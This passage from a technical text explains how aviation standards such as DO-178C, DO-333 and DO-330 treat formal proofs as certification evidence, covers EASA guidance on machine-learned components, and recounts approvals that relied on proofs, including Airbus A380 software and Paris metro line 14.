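Aviation has detailed rules for accepting formal results as evidence. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets objectives that depend on how much harm a failure could do, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). Its supplement DO-333, which RTCA published in 2011, explains how a developer can meet some of these objectives with formal methods. It sets three general conditions:

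- The notation must have a precise, mathematically defined meaning.
- The developer must justify that the method is sound, so that it never reports a property as true when it may be false.
- The developer must describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis.

The soundness condition excludes a search that stops after a fixed number of steps, unless the developer shows that longer runs don't matter. It would also exclude value iteration with the usual stopping rule. For a network verifier, a proof about the algorithm isn't enough if it doesn't account for how the program rounds its results.

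The condition on assumptions is often harder to meet. The developer of the braking car would need evidence that its brakes deliver 5 m/s² on every road where it may drive. The assumptions for ACAS X include exact sensor data and an intruder that doesn't manoeuvre. Only measurements or operating limits can justify such assumptions.

If these conditions hold, a proof can replace many reviews and some tests. It can show that a design meets its requirements, or that code meets its detailed specification for every permitted input. Developers normally measure how much of the code their tests execute, to find missing tests and code that serves no requirement. If they replace those tests with proofs, they have to show by other means that the set of requirements is complete and that the code contains nothing unintended.

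| Claim | Can a proof support it? | What else the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The code meets its detailed specification | Yes, in place of tests of individual functions | Evidence that compilation preserves the proved property |
| The program never divides by zero or overflows | Yes | Justified limits on its inputs |
| The software works on the actual computer | Only in part | Tests on that computer, including timing and interaction with devices |
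| The model matches the vehicle and its surroundings | No | Measurements, simulation and trials |
| The specification describes safe behaviour | Only in part; a tool can find contradictions | Hazard analysis and human review |

DO-333 still requires tests on the real computer, because a proof about code can't reveal a wrongly connected sensor or a processor fault.

### Qualifying the checker

A developer who relies on a tool's output without checking it separately must also show that the tool is fit for the purpose. The companion standard DO-330 sets out how to do this, with five levels of rigour from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on the damage the tool could do. A code generator for level A software needs TQL-1 because it can insert a fault, while a verification tool normally needs only TQL-5 because the worst it can do is fail to detect one. If the developer also uses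 the verification tool's results to justify skipping other work, the requirement rises to TQL-4 for the two most critical software levels.

At TQL-5, the developer mainly has to state what the tool must do and show by tests that it does so in its intended use. Such tests may reveal little about the tool's errors. For example, VAL's mistake about facts remained through years of use in competitions, and a test suite built from ordinary tasks would not have found it.

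Certificates can avoid the problem, because the developer then has to qualify only the checker, which is smaller than the solver and changes less often. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) examined this option for model checkers in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a report for NASA. A verified checker would suit this approach well, although its unverified file reader would still need tests. Even a small checker can contain errors, such as the always-true test in Helve.

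### Learned components

The usual certification objectives don't suit neural networks well. DO-178C expects developers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, but nobody can trace an individual weight in a network to one. The amount of code the tests execute is also a poor measure of how thoroughly they test the network. The code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so one input can execute nearly all of it while leaving most of the network's behaviour untested.

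The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people (level 1) and systems that work with them as a team (level 2), and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represents those conditions, and verify both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft. Formal methods are one possible way to show that the model's output is stable when its inputs change slightly. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, a first proposal to turn such guidance into regulatory material.

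The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, through their joint working group G-34/WG-114, have been writing a process standard for learned components, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. Its first edition covers models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, so it would not apply to a policy that keeps learning in flight.

EASA has also studied proofs about neural networks. In 2023, it and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, on a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. Among other things, the research project examined whether the estimate stays stable under small changes to the sensor readings. The project did not lead to an approval. A stable estimate can also be consistently wrong, so tests on data are still needed to establish its accuracy.

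### Approvals that relied on proofs

Authorities have accepted proofs for conventional software. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) describes how Airbus replaced tests of individual functions with proofs for some of its flight software. The tool, Caveat, took C functions with formal statements of what each must do and tried to prove that the code did it. Airbus used the method on part of the A380's software, and the European and US authorities certified that aircraft in December 2006, before DO-333 existed. Airbus still tested the complete software on its target computers.

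*Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) describes an earlier case, the software that keeps trains apart on the driverless line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in October 1998. The developers wrote a formal specification in the B language, refined it step by step into a program of about 86,000 lines, and proved about 27,800 statements in the process. They did not test individual modules, but they did test the whole system and found no further errors in the proved software.

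The metro is a favourable case because trains run on a closed track and engineers could write down exactly when a train may move. There appears to be no public example of an aviation authority approving a learned decision-making component mainly because of a formal proof.
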